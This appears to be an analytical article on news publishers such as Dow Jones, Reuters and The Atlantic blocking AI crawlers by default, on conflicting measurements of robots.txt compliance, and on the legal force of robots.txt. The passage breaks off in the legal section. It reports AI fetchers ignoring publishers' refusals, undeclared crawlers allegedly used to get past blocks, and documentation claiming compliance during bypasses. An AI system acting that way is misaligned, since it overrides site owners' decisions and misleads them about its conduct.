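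Dow Jones's refusal might have the most force against companies that need new articles every day, such as those that want to answer questions about this morning's markets. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less prominent in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). A company that copied the Journal's archive years ago loses little when Dow Jones refuses its training crawler today. Losing access would do more harm to a company that needs current news, if its bots comply or Dow Jones can stop them.

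A proper test of whether refusing bots by default leads to more licences would compare publishers of similar size and quality that do and don't refuse them, and count the licences each group signed afterwards. A simple count would mislead, because large publishers with valuable archives are more likely to attract buyers whether or not their robots.txt files block bots.

At least one lawsuit has clearly succeeded. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company, according to Tobitt. News Corp's case against Brave may also have succeeded, if the undisclosed terms include a licence.

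## Other publishers that block by default

Dow Jones adopted its allowlist in the same month as Reuters and Time and some months after The Atlantic and People Inc. Most public information about those four publishers' policies comes from their own executives, who want AI companies to believe that blocking works and costs publishers little.

### The Atlantic's scorecard

In the summer of 2025, The Atlantic's chief executive, Nick Thompson, and its chief product officer, Gitesh Gohel, began tracking in a spreadsheet which AI crawlers visited the site and which brought in readers or subscribers. According to Digiday's *Inside The Atlantic’s AI bot blocking strategy*, they use the results to decide which crawlers to admit. OpenAI has a licence, so The Atlantic doesn't block it. The Atlantic admits other AI crawlers only if they bring in readers or subscribers.

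Thompson and Gohel review the figures every week but have not set a minimum that an AI company must meet to avoid being blocked. Thompson says the threshold is "somewhere between zero and a lot". The Atlantic will block a company that brings it one subscriber, but 1,000 subscribers at $80 each would be worth $80,000, though they would add less than 0.1% to the magazine's more than one million subscribers.

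Thompson weighs these gains against the drawbacks of helping an AI company build a competing product and losing leverage to negotiate with it or sue it. He doesn't quantify these drawbacks, so the decision remains a judgement. Counting visitors by AI platform also doesn't show which of a company's bots brought them, so a training crawler could look useful because of readers who came through the same company's search crawler.

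One crawler that The Atlantic blocked tried to return 564,000 times in seven days, or almost once a second, but the block kept it from accessing the articles.

The Atlantic's policy may be narrower than Dow Jones's. Deck describes it as admitting only bots whose operators have licensing deals or that drive significant traffic, which would make it an allowlist. But Thompson spoke to Digiday about AI crawlers, and nothing he said suggests that an unfamiliar archiver or advertising bot also needs approval.

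Several AI companies contacted Thompson after he publicised the scorecard, but the talks led nowhere.

### People Inc. and the 30,000 user agents

People Inc. (formerly Dotdash Meredith), which publishes People magazine, moved to an allowlist at the start of 2026. It enforces the list with server-level blocks, whereas Dow Jones has described only a change to robots.txt. Jonathan Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, says the company blocks unauthorised bots aggressively and admits legitimate crawlers, usually under a licensing agreement (Pachal, 2026, *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI*).

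Lindsay Van Kirk, People Inc.'s senior vice president of innovation, said at an industry event in May 2026 that the company had gone from blocking about 2,100 user agents to more than 30,000. The old blocklist was about as long as Known Agents' entire catalogue of AI-related bots, but it covered only about 7% of the user agents People Inc. now blocks.

The number of companies behind those names is probably much smaller, because one operator can use several names or change the version number in one. Many of the 30,000 names may also account for just a few requests each. The figure is good evidence that nobody can keep a complete blocklist, but it is little help in estimating how much copying the old blocklist missed.

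The switch also broke all of the company's email syndication for about five minutes, because the email systems use bots to check that links work before publishing anything. "We forgot", Van Kirk said, according to Digiday. People Inc. evidently found this fault quickly, but a problem with a forgotten bot that visits once a month could take much longer to notice. IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising and hosted the event, published a guide to bot blocking the same month.

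People Inc. says that blocking has helped it sell access. It was already blocking most AI crawlers through Cloudflare when it joined Microsoft's marketplace for publishers' content, where Microsoft's Copilot assistant was to be the first buyer. Digital Watch's *Microsoft deal signals pay-per-use path for AI access to People Inc. content* reports that Microsoft pays for what it uses, which People Inc. calls "à la carte", while its earlier agreement with OpenAI was closer to "all-you-can-eat". Payment by use gives a publisher a direct reason to stop free copying, because a buyer may not pay for an article it can get elsewhere for nothing.

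### Reuters and its four tests

Reuters went "from a default allow-all to a default disallow all" in May 2026, in the words of Josh London, who runs its direct-to-consumer and professional businesses. London told Digiday that a bot must offer a "fair value exchange", which Reuters judges under four headings:

- **Licensing:** the bot's operator pays for the content.
- **Traffic:** the bot helps to bring in readers, who may subscribe or see advertisements.
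- **Site function:** the website needs the bot in order to work.
- **Monetization:** the bot helps Reuters earn money in other ways, as the bots of advertising exchanges and buying systems do.

Reuters monitored its bot traffic for two years before it began blocking bots by default. Hardel, its head of licensing, said this gave the company enough data to identify the bots it could block without affecting revenue. The resulting robots.txt file allows crawlers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and OpenAI and disallows other bots from most of the site, according to Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*.

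Meta has a licence from Reuters, but neither Digiday nor Search Engine Journal mentions a Meta bot on the list. News agencies deliver articles to their customers, so a licensee may not need to crawl the website.

London said that by June the change had not reduced traffic to the site. That was only about a month after the switch, too soon to rule out a gradual loss of readers who find Reuters through search engines or chatbots. Reuters had also chosen to block bots that it expected to be of little value, so its result may not apply to a publisher that hasn't done the monitoring. An independent study that compares publishers over a longer period is better evidence.

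Hardel also said that Reuters spends less on serving its site, and that the saving can "almost" cover the bill from the company that blocks the bots. Robots.txt accounts for only part of the saving, because Reuters also uses monitoring tools and server-level enforcement. A bot that ignores robots.txt costs as much to serve as before unless something else stops it.

Phil Andraos, the general manager of Reuters Digital, said that the file, as a public list of approved bots, also gives the company a benchmark for spotting unauthorised scraping. With an allowlist, staff who find an unfamiliar bot in the server logs already know that it had no permission, whereas with a blocklist they would first have to decide whether they object to it. Somebody still has to check the logs, though, and Hardel admitted that Reuters doesn't have the resources to watch everything.

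### Time's 70 bots

Time switched to blocking bots by default in the same month and allows about 70, slightly more than The Wall Street Journal. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said the allowed bots include crawlers from the big AI companies and social platforms, as well as the automated systems that keep Time's website running. The company ScalePost manages the AI bots for Time.

Time has its own reason to welcome AI crawlers. It is developing a product to help advertisers make their brands more visible in chatbots' answers, and Howard said the site's high standing with AI bots can help support that product. If Time blocked most AI companies, it would presumably have less of this expertise to sell.

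Time and The Atlantic therefore treat AI companies quite differently, although the press describes both as blocking by default. A publisher that blocks by default can still allow as many bots as it likes. Howard gave Digiday no figures for how the switch affected Time's traffic or costs.

### How Cloudflare enforces a refusal

Pollitt (2026), in *Should I Block AI Crawlers At Robots.txt Or Server Level?*, says a website can enforce a block on AI crawlers at its own server, a firewall or a content delivery network, a group of computers around the world that store copies of a site's pages and deliver them to readers.

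Cloudflare provides a firewall and a delivery network. When a bot requests an article on a customer's site, the request reaches Cloudflare first. If Cloudflare refuses it, the publisher's server doesn't have to produce the page. Will Allen, a vice president at Cloudflare, told Digiday that a publisher first audits the bots that visit, then decides which ones create enough value to justify access, and finally enforces the decision.

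On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI bots unless the site owner allows them, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Before that, owners could choose to block these bots, but if they did nothing, the bots got in. Cloudflare served about 20% of the web at the time, so its default could affect far more sites than any publisher's robots.txt. The policy was narrower than the Dow Jones rule, however, because it applied only to AI bots.

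The Associated Press, Time and The Atlantic all supported the change. Publishers that had been adding bots to their blocklists one at a time could now use a single switch, ending what Digiday's *Media Briefing* called a game of "Whack-a-Mole". The Atlantic started its scorecard with Cloudflare's tool three weeks after the launch. Thompson said the magazine had struggled to track and block bots on its own because AI companies use third-party scrapers and browsers that run without a screen.

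Cloudflare (2025) announced two milder options on the same day. Customers could have Cloudflare write and manage robots.txt entries that disallow AI training, or block AI bots only on the parts of a site with ads. The second option suits a publisher that wants AI bots to read its subscription offers or "about" page but not the articles that earn ad revenue.

Cloudflare also began testing a system called pay per crawl. A site's owner sets one price per request for the whole site and can exempt chosen crawlers from paying. For example, if The Atlantic had charged one cent per request, the operator of the crawler that tried to access it 564,000 times in a week would have owed $5,640, assuming the operator agreed to pay and every request succeeded.

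A flat price is simple, but it means a new investigation costs the same as a ten-year-old recipe. CJR also asks whether a large newspaper could charge several times as much per crawl as a local one. IBM's *Cloudflare wants to save the internet from the risks of “zero-click” content* reports that Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, presented the default block as the first step towards a marketplace where AI companies and publishers of all sizes could trade.

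Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that such barriers divide the web into areas where fewer crawlers are allowed. People then face more logins, subscription demands and checks that they are human. Default blocking makes access even harder for bots that nobody has a commercial reason to approve, such as a student's research crawler. A publisher that applies Reuters' four tests strictly would turn that crawler away even if it did no harm.

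### A newsroom that couldn't see its scrapers

Staff at Bay City News, which runs Local News Matters, review the effects of their journalism every week, but their Google Analytics setup can't detect many of the scrapers, as Local News Matters explains. That was a problem even before they chose which bots to block. Google Analytics counts a visit when a JavaScript program in the page runs in the visitor's browser. A scraper that downloads only the page's HTML never runs the program, so its visit isn't counted.

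A newsroom in this position couldn't copy The Atlantic's scorecard, because it could count the few readers who arrive from chatbots but not the pages that AI companies scrape. To count those pages, it would need logs from its server or network provider and someone with time to read them. The scrapers bring in no other income: "They don't generate ads. They don't donate."

Bay City News Labs, the newsroom's experimental arm, looked for partners to work on the problem and planned to share what it learned with other local newsrooms. Nakashima recounts that by November 2026 the newsroom had found a way to block the bots that ignored its robots.txt. Small publishers probably gain the most from a default like Cloudflare's, because another company keeps the list of bots up to date for them.

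### The case for friction

"Friction is really the goal," Van Kirk said at the May event, and she doesn't claim that People Inc. can keep every bot out. In her account, blocking all bots by default adds two seconds to most scrapers' requests. Some scrapers then pay to send their requests through home internet connections so that they look like ordinary readers, which cuts into their profit. If copying becomes slower and more expensive, a licence becomes more attractive.

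The effect of a two-second delay depends on what the scraper is doing. Copying a million old articles one after another would take an extra 23 days, but making 1,000 requests at a time would cut that to about 33 minutes. A chatbot that opens a page while its user waits can't hide the delay as easily, so such delays, like Dow Jones's refusal, should most affect companies that need today's news.

The cost of the home connections matters less if a scraper can sell each copy many times. Suppose a reseller charges half a cent per query, which was Brave's starting price, and spends a tenth of a cent to fetch a page. If it fetches a new page for every query, it spends a fifth of its revenue on the workaround. If it answers 100 queries from one stored copy, it spends 0.2%. Van Kirk's argument is sound in principle, but publishers would need to know what scrapers pay and charge to tell whether the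 blocks hurt them financially.

The evidence that blocking bots leads to licensing deals comes mostly from publishers' accounts of their own negotiations. Hardel told Digiday that blocking has helped bring companies into negotiations with Reuters, and People Inc. says much the same. The Atlantic's scorecard led to enquiries but no deals. Reuters and People Inc., like News Corp, might have found buyers without blocking bots.

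Wikipedia's experience gives the argument some indirect support. CJR's *AI agents are coming for news* reports that Wikipedia had offered a paid service for years, but AI companies kept scraping its pages for free and straining its servers. A convenient way to pay evidently wasn't enough while free copying remained easy. But Wikipedia began to win licences after it publicly criticised the companies, so embarrassment, and not only obstacles to scraping, may persuade them to pay.

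### Critics of blocking

Joseph Varvara, an executive at the payments company Supertab, argues in "Blocking AI bots is not an AI strategy" that publishers need more than a list of bots to block. He says that if publishers know which machines visit, what content those machines access and how often, they can find possible customers and set better prices. He wrote the piece for the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, whose newsletter, *DCN InContext* (2026), summarised it on 1 October.

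Varvara works for a company that would benefit if publishers charged bots instead of refusing them, but the advice is sensible. As an objection to The Atlantic and Reuters it is weak, because both studied their bots before deciding what to refuse. It applies better to a publisher that copies somebody else's list and never looks at its own logs.

Varvara's point also shows a disadvantage of relying on robots.txt alone. A bot that obeys a full disallow reads the file and leaves, so the publisher never learns which articles it would have crawled. A server-level block can record every page the bot tries to open. The Atlantic could count 564,000 attempts by one crawler because the crawler kept trying. A publisher can use such a count to show an AI company how much the company depends on the site.

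The chief executive of TollBit, which sells a system for charging AI bots, advises against blanket blocking because it encourages bots to evade detection, Digiday reports. This is a real drawback, since publishers would rather have bots identify themselves than pose as readers. But if a publisher lets every bot in to discourage evasion, it can no longer charge them for access.

Roberts concedes that People Inc. can't stop every bot, because some pose as Google's crawler, change internet addresses as soon as the company blocks them, or use home connections. Pachal makes the broadest criticism, arguing that if a company with People Inc.'s resources can't keep bots out, a smaller newsroom has no chance, and publishers should put their effort into what happens after a bot gets in.

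The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Blocking can be worthwhile without stopping every scraper, and Van Kirk's argument requires only that it make scraping expensive. Roberts also replied to Pachal that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI declare their crawlers and aren't the stealth bots in question. A publisher can refuse a declared crawler at little expense. Third-party scrapers are harder to block, and they may supply many buyers even if they account for a small share of bots.

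Pachal wants publishers to block unlicensed training crawlers, but he doesn't expect most publishers to earn anything from training, since only about four in ten of 94 announced AI licensing deals still include training rights.

For small publishers, the weakest part of the friction argument is the assumption that someone will pay for their content. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, calls large licensing deals outliers. He thinks News Corp made a good deal with OpenAI, but that other publishers draw the wrong lesson from it. Search Engine Journal likewise suggests that default blocking could remain a tool for big publishers, because a small site can lose visibility in AI search without receiving an offer. Lower server costs may be a better reason for a small site to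 block bots.

Some small publishers hope to benefit from other companies' efforts. Digiday quotes the anonymous head of one media company, who called the company a "free rider" that was too small to sue OpenAI but wanted to stay close to firms such as Cloudflare and TollBit.

### SPUR's shared standards

Publishers have also begun to work together, which the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, describes as a third option besides signing deals and suing. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News founded one such group, SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), in February 2026. It grew from 36 members in June to more than 80, in over 20 countries, in October, when The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist joined (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). The Atlantic is also a member.

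SPUR develops common rules and technical tools but doesn't sell licences for its members, who still make their own agreements. Search Engine Journal argued in June that 36 publishers blocking together would be harder to dismiss than one, but SPUR's published aims don't commit members to blocking anything by default.

SPUR launched its first standard in October 2026. It gives AI companies a way to record when they retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or show it to a user, and to send those records to the publisher. The records would give publishers information that an allowlist doesn't. Reuters can see in its logs that an approved bot fetched an article, but not how many answers the article then appeared in.

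Such records would be most valuable under agreements like the one between People Inc. and Microsoft, where payment depends on use. A publisher could also use them to negotiate a renewal, because it would know how often a chatbot relied on its reporting. But the standard depends on AI companies' cooperation. A licensed company can promise in its contract to send the records, and a publisher can make that promise a condition for staying on its allowlist, but a scraper that hides its identity has no reason to report anything.

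## Whether AI bots obey robots.txt

Dow Jones's disallow rule keeps out only the bots whose operators obey it, and the two best-known measurements of compliance seem to contradict each other. Known Agents reported in August 2026 that AI scrapers and data providers follow robots.txt 97.8% of the time. TollBit found that 30% of AI bots' scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 broke explicit rules, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

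Both companies have a commercial interest in whether bots obey robots.txt. Known Agents supplies publishers with robots.txt files that update automatically, which are of little use if bots ignore them, while TollBit's system for charging bots looks more necessary if they do. The two numbers can still both be right, because the companies count different things and include different bots.

### How Known Agents gets 97.8%

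Known Agents doesn't count broken rules. It estimates how far a bot's traffic falls on sites that disallow it. The method that Known Agents publishes with its index has four steps:

1. For each bot and each day, it takes the sites that allow the bot and averages the bot's share of their pageviews.
2. It multiplies that share by the total pageviews of a site that disallows the bot everywhere. This gives the number of pages the bot should have opened if robots.txt had no effect.
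3. It compares that number with the pages the bot did open. The score is 100 × (1 − actual ÷ expected), or zero if the result is negative.
4. It averages the scores over sites and days, and then over bots, giving every bot the same weight.

If a crawler makes 0.5% of pageviews on the sites that allow it, Known Agents expects it to make 50 visits to a site that disallows it and has 10,000 pageviews. If the crawler makes only five, it scores 90%.

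The 97.8% therefore means that the average bot's traffic was about 98% lower than expected. It isn't the share of bots that obey or the share of requests that were for permitted pages. By early November the figure had dropped to 90.9%, so the remaining traffic had risen from 2.2% to 9.1% of the expected amount. The scores cover only the latest 28 days and the qualifying bots and sites change, so the drop may not reflect any change in behaviour.

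The minimum score of zero also inflates the scores of bots that visit irregularly. For example, a crawler that never reads robots.txt and visits each site on one day in ten would score 100% on the nine days without a visit. If it opened ten times the expected number of pages on the tenth day, it would score zero, because the formula goes no lower, and its average would still be 90%. This may be one reason why even the worst bot in the index, SeltzSitemapFetcher, scores 60.5%.

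A low score in Known Agents' index doesn't prove that a bot disobeys robots.txt. Googlebot, which TollBit's *State of the Bots* describes as respecting robots.txt, is among the 15 lowest-scoring bots, with 89.9%. A site that disallows a bot in robots.txt may also block it at the server, so the score can reflect the firewall's effect rather than that of robots.txt. Known Agents says that the score doesn't establish causation.

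### How TollBit gets 30%

The first issue of TollBit's *State of the Bots* covers requests to its customers' websites in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit recorded 294 million scrapes by AI bots in that period, of which 9.7 million (3.3%) were for pages that robots.txt disallowed for the bot.

The count includes user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User, while Known Agents' 97.8% covers only training crawlers and companies that collect data for AI systems. This is probably the most important difference between the two figures, because ChatGPT-User had the worst record of obeying robots.txt in TollBit's data for late 2025. Digiday reports that 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes were from sites that had explicitly disallowed it.

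TollBit divides the bypasses by all scrapes, including those on sites that allow the bot, so the rate depends on publishers as well as bots. If a bot never reads robots.txt and visits 100 sites equally often, its bypass rate is 10% when ten of the sites disallow it and 40% when 40 do. Some of the increase since 2024 may therefore come from publishers adding rules. ChatGPT-User could also be ignoring robots.txt completely and still have a rate of 42%, if the sites that disallow it would receive 42% of its requests even without their rules.

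Some bypasses are not deliberate. Most AI companies say their bots need 24 to 72 hours to register a change in robots.txt, and TollBit acknowledges that requests during this delay may account for some of its total. Impostors may account for more of it. *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* (Darth Sahara, 2026) points out that TollBit's figures don't rule out bots that use a false name. Known Agents excludes impostors where it can verify a bot's identity.

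Known Agents' data suggest that impersonation matters. Impostors using ChatGPT-User's name make about 0.2% of pageviews on the average site in Known Agents' index. AI fetchers make about 1.1% of pageviews on news sites, and ChatGPT-User does 72.3% of AI fetching overall, so it should make about 0.8% of pageviews on news sites. That would be one fake visit for every four that Known Agents counts as ChatGPT-User fetching. The estimate is very rough, and the ratio may be unusually high this autumn because somebody is impersonating AI bots to look for security holes in websites.

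TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* and Digiday both give TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 as 30%. Some reports give 13%, but that number is almost certainly from the second quarter, because TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) published it, as 13.3%, on 8 September, before the last quarter began.

### One disobedient bot in fifty

About 98% of bots can obey robots.txt while 30% of requests violate it. In an invented example, 50 bots request 10,000 pages from a group of websites in a week. Forty-nine of them obey robots.txt and make 7,000 requests, all for permitted pages. The other bot ignores robots.txt and makes 3,000 requests, all for disallowed pages.

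Although 98% of bots obey robots.txt, 30% of requests bypass it. A publisher should use the first figure to judge how many AI companies respect its wishes and the second to judge how much copying still goes on.

Known Agents argues that the few bots that ignore robots.txt are "usually small and have limited reach". Its index only partly supports this. The crawlers of three large Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, score between 77% and 79%. Their reach is limited so far, as together they account for about 5% of the index's AI training activity. But the argument fails for user-triggered fetchers, because ChatGPT-User, one of the bots most widely reported to ignore robots.txt, does most of the fetching.

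Suppose one of the websites in the example disallows bots by default and approves none of the fifty. The 49 bots that obey robots.txt stop making requests, and the fiftieth makes all the requests that remain. The bypass rate therefore rises to 100%, even though the site receives far fewer requests than before. A publisher in Dow Jones's position would learn more from the number of requests that stopped than from the percentage of requests that break the rules.

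Under a blocklist, a bot that no robots.txt file mentions usually has no rule to break, so it can appear compliant simply because site owners haven't heard of it. PPC Land makes this point about TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, in which only 9% of European sites disallowed Claude-User, Anthropic's user-triggered fetcher, compared with 26% in North America. Of the 569 startup websites that Mehri and colleagues examined, 467 named no AI crawler.

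A default disallow removes this loophole. An unlisted bot bypasses robots.txt whenever it opens a page outside the permitted sections, starting with its first visit, so switching from a blocklist can immediately make bots look less obedient. TollBit might still miss these bypasses. According to Darth Sahara, it counts pages that a publisher has explicitly disallowed for the specific bot, and a rule addressed to all bots may not qualify.

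### The first half of 2026

TollBit's latest report, for January to June 2026, gives a figure of about 15% for AI bots bypassing robots.txt, but news outlets disagree about what it measures. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that about 15% of identified page-fetching bots reached disallowed pages on European sites. Darth Sahara reports that about 15% of requests by AI bots bypassed robots.txt on European and North American sites together.

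Darth Sahara's reading is more likely. TollBit's earlier reports all counted requests. Search Engine Journal's examples of page fetchers also include ByteDance's Bytespider, which Known Agents and others class as a training crawler, so "page fetchers" here probably means AI bots in general.

| Period | Share of AI bots' requests that were bypasses | ChatGPT-User | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | not given | TollBit |
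| April to June 2025 | 13.3% | not given | TollBit |
| October to December 2025 | 30% | 42% | Digiday |
| January to June 2026 | about 15% | 54% (Europe) | Darth Sahara |

If the figures are comparable, the overall rate of noncompliance halved in 2026, while ChatGPT-User's rose. The overall drop may not mean that bots became more compliant, because TollBit's customers change and the 2026 figure covers only two regions.

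Sources also differ on what the figures for individual bots measure. Darth Sahara reports 54% for ChatGPT-User on European sites, 48% for Bytespider and 42% for PerplexityBot, as shares of recorded cases. Search Engine Journal says that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot, the crawler of the AI search company You.com, each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them. A bot can reach a site with a single request, so it can reach a large share of sites while making few requests.

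Known Agents gives YouBot a score of 100.0%, but TollBit can still record a bypass by the same bot. If YouBot used to open 10,000 pages a week on a site and now opens one, TollBit can count that visit as a bypass while Known Agents' score rounds to 100%. The two sources could also differ because YouBot changed its behaviour between the first half of the year and the autumn.

The Known Agents and TollBit data on ChatGPT-User are harder to reconcile. The bot isn't among Known Agents' 15 worst, so its score, if it has one, should be at least 89.9%. The zero minimum could explain much of the gap, because a fetcher visits a small site only when somebody asks about it. For a large news publisher, whose articles people ask about every day, TollBit's figure is probably the better guide.

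### Two experiments

It is hard to tell from measurements of live websites whether bots obey robots.txt, because firewalls, impostor bots and changes to the files also affect the results. Experiments can separate these effects better because the researchers write the rules themselves.

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025, first released in 2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues put robots.txt files on websites they controlled and observed which AI crawlers obeyed them. Of the 24 user agents they studied, three are only names that site owners can use in robots.txt and have no crawler of their own. The researchers got results for eight of the other 21. Seven obeyed (Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ChatGPT-User, ClaudeBot, GPTBot and Meta-ExternalAgent), and Bytespider did not.

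Seven of the eight crawlers with a result obeyed robots.txt, which is encouraging, but the 13 without a result include PerplexityBot and two bots whose operators sell data, Diffbot and omgili. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about third-party scrapers, which are a large part of the reason for disallowing bots by default. The result for ChatGPT-User is also out of date, given TollBit's later records and OpenAI's current statements about the bot.

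Mehri and colleagues cite a controlled experiment from 2025 that tested three versions of robots.txt and found that bots obeyed the stricter ones less. Bots that analyse search rankings were the most obedient, and search engine crawlers were among the least. AI assistants and AI data scrapers were in between. Impostors probably committed some of the violations attributed to otherwise obedient bots.

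Lower compliance with stricter rules is a concern for Dow Jones, since a file that disallows the whole site is about as strict as robots.txt can be. Part of the effect may arise because milder rules are easier to obey by accident. A bot might not have visited the one directory that a mild rule closes anyway, but it can comply with `Disallow: /` by accident only if it never visits the site.

### Does a reader's question cancel the rule?

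OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all say that their training and search crawlers obey robots.txt. Search Engine Journal and PPC Land report that the companies' policies differ for bots that open a page at a user's request.

| Company | User-triggered fetcher | Stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules may not apply |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | It generally ignores the rules |
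| Anthropic | Claude-User | It obeys the rules |

Google takes the same position as OpenAI and Perplexity. It says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt, and in March 2026 it added a bot named Google-Agent to its list of these fetchers.

On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed its statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt, a change that the consultant Pieter Serraris noticed. Three-quarters of the October to December period had passed by then. Unless most of the bypasses came in December, ChatGPT-User was already opening disallowed pages on a large scale while OpenAI still stated in its documentation that the bot complied.

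The argument for the exception is that the bot acts for a person. Browsers don't check robots.txt, so a reader who may open an article in a browser should also be able to have ChatGPT open it. A fetcher that opens one page on request also puts much less load on a server than the crawlers Koster designed robots.txt for.

The comparison with a browser fails if the company keeps the page for other people. In 2025 TollBit built one-page websites that displayed a code, changed the code every second, and asked several chatbots for it hundreds of times from different accounts. ChatGPT fetched the page for one user's question and gave the same code to other users for about 30 minutes before fetching it again. Gemini kept its copy for about 15 minutes and used it only for the same account.

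Anthropic's policy gives publishers more control. TollBit logged Claude-User requesting robots.txt before it opened the test page, but the site disallowed nothing, so the test doesn't show whether the bot obeys a refusal. Claude also kept its copy of the page longest, for at least the 16 days of the test and across accounts. If it still works this way, an article Claude copied last week could keep appearing in its answers for some time after the publisher disallows Claude-User.

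AI applications also send publishers few readers in return. In the second quarter of 2025, they made 135 real-time scrapes for each visitor they sent, according to TollBit.

Still, the exception matters less to Dow Jones than to most publishers. Dow Jones has probably approved ChatGPT-User, the most prominent bot ignoring robots.txt in TollBit's data, under News Corp's licence with OpenAI. If so, the bot's visits to the Journal are not bypasses.

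### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

A bot can also avoid the question of whether it obeys robots.txt by not identifying itself. Complaints about Perplexity go back at least to 2024, when Forbes accused the company of using Forbes's investigative stories without proper attribution or permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Several AI companies said to be ignoring robots dot txt exclusion*.

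In its first report, TollBit concluded from indirect evidence that Perplexity must have used bots that didn't identify themselves, in addition to PerplexityBot. PerplexityBot scraped one website 545 times in the second half of 2024, yet Perplexity sent that site 10,382 visitors, or 19 per scrape. Typical AI search engines sent fewer than one visitor per 100 scrapes.

Other explanations are possible. Perplexity could have shown many users a link from a single stored copy, or found the link in another company's index. It also said at the time that it might still list a blocked page's domain and headline with a brief summary. But stored copies would have to be reused extremely often to produce a ratio more than 2,000 times the usual one, so the evidence suggests that the pages came from some other source.

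In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to read websites that had refused its declared ones. Cloudflare had set up new websites and disallowed all bots in their robots.txt files. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity answered with details of their content. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Perplexity denied wrongdoing, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's and that an assistant that opens a page for a user is not a crawler. The first point, if correct, would reduce the traffic attributable to Perplexity, but it wouldn't alone explain the answers about the test sites. The second is the usual argument for user-triggered fetchers, but it is not a reason for such a fetcher not to identify itself. Cloudflare had a commercial interest in publicising the case, though its test was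 simple enough for others to repeat.

The Dow Jones suit against Perplexity is mainly about copying, so it doesn't depend on who is right about the crawlers.

In late 2024, the average site in TollBit's data received about 1.9 million scrapes from undeclared bots, which don't identify themselves, and 2.1 million from identified AI bots. TollBit's bypass rates exclude the undeclared scrapes, and Known Agents can't score bots it doesn't recognise. Any undeclared bot that scrapes Dow Jones's news sites violates the company's policy, but a bot that hides its identity is unlikely to obey robots.txt.

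### Which bots the Dow Jones file should stop

Dow Jones can expect its robots.txt file to stop most declared training crawlers that it hasn't approved. ClaudeBot, Meta's training crawler and Amazonbot account for half of the AI training activity in Known Agents' index, and all three obeyed robots.txt in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Dow Jones may have approved Meta's crawler, since Meta has a licence. CCBot, whose copies of web pages many developers use, also obeyed in the experiment and scores 89.2% in the index.

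AI search crawlers from the large American companies should mostly comply too. Claude-SearchBot, for example, scores 99.5%. Some user-triggered fetchers should also comply. Apart from ChatGPT-User, the two busiest are Claude-User, which Anthropic says obeys robots.txt, and DuckDuckGo's DuckAssistBot, which scores 99.3%. Together they account for nearly three-quarters of AI fetching by bots other than ChatGPT-User.

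The robots.txt file will probably reduce but not end visits from the Chinese developers' crawlers. Bytespider is less likely to obey it, since it disobeyed in the experiment and still had one of the highest bypass rates in 2026. Brave's crawler, which scores 83.8%, is hard to predict because Brave and News Corp have since settled their dispute on undisclosed terms. Perplexity-User will visit whenever a user asks for a page, unless a server-level block or an agreement prevents it.

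Robots.txt is least effective against third-party scrapers. TollBit (2026) keeps an index of companies that sell scraping services, and many of them don't obey robots.txt by default. The Dow Jones file gives these companies notice but doesn't block their scrapers.

Dow Jones has better data on whether bots obey its robots.txt than TollBit or Known Agents. It could compare how many pages each unlisted bot opened in April 2026 and in June, after checking IP addresses to remove impostors and leaving out any bot that it also blocks at the server. This would show which declared bots obeyed the new file, but not whether a bot that disappeared in May came back under another name.

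## Ziff Davis v. OpenAI and the legal force of robots.txt

A company probably doesn't break US law merely because its bot ignores Dow Jones's robots.txt file. It may still break the law by copying the articles, breaching the site's terms of use or bypassing a barrier that actually blocks access. The leading decision came in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET and more than 40 other online titles. According to Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman's blog, it was the first ruling in an AI copyright case on whether ignoring robots.txt amounts to breaking a digital lock.

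### Why Ziff Davis called robots.txt a lock

Ziff Davis doesn't usually put its articles behind a paywall, but it disallowed GPTBot in robots.txt and alleged that GPTBot copied its articles anyway.

Two of Ziff Davis's nine claims were for ordinary copyright infringement. The fifth claim relied on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote that provision with DVD and software piracy in mind.

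Section 1201(a) is attractive even to a publisher that can sue for infringement. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). If opening each article counted as a separate act, a company whose crawler opened 100,000 articles would owe at least $20 million. A fair use defense may also fail against a Section 1201(a) claim. Courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to infringement, and where it need not be, a publisher might win even if the copying was lawful.

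Ziff Davis had to establish two points:

1. Robots.txt "effectively controls access" to the articles. Under the statute, a measure does this if visitors need to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to get in. A password is the obvious example.
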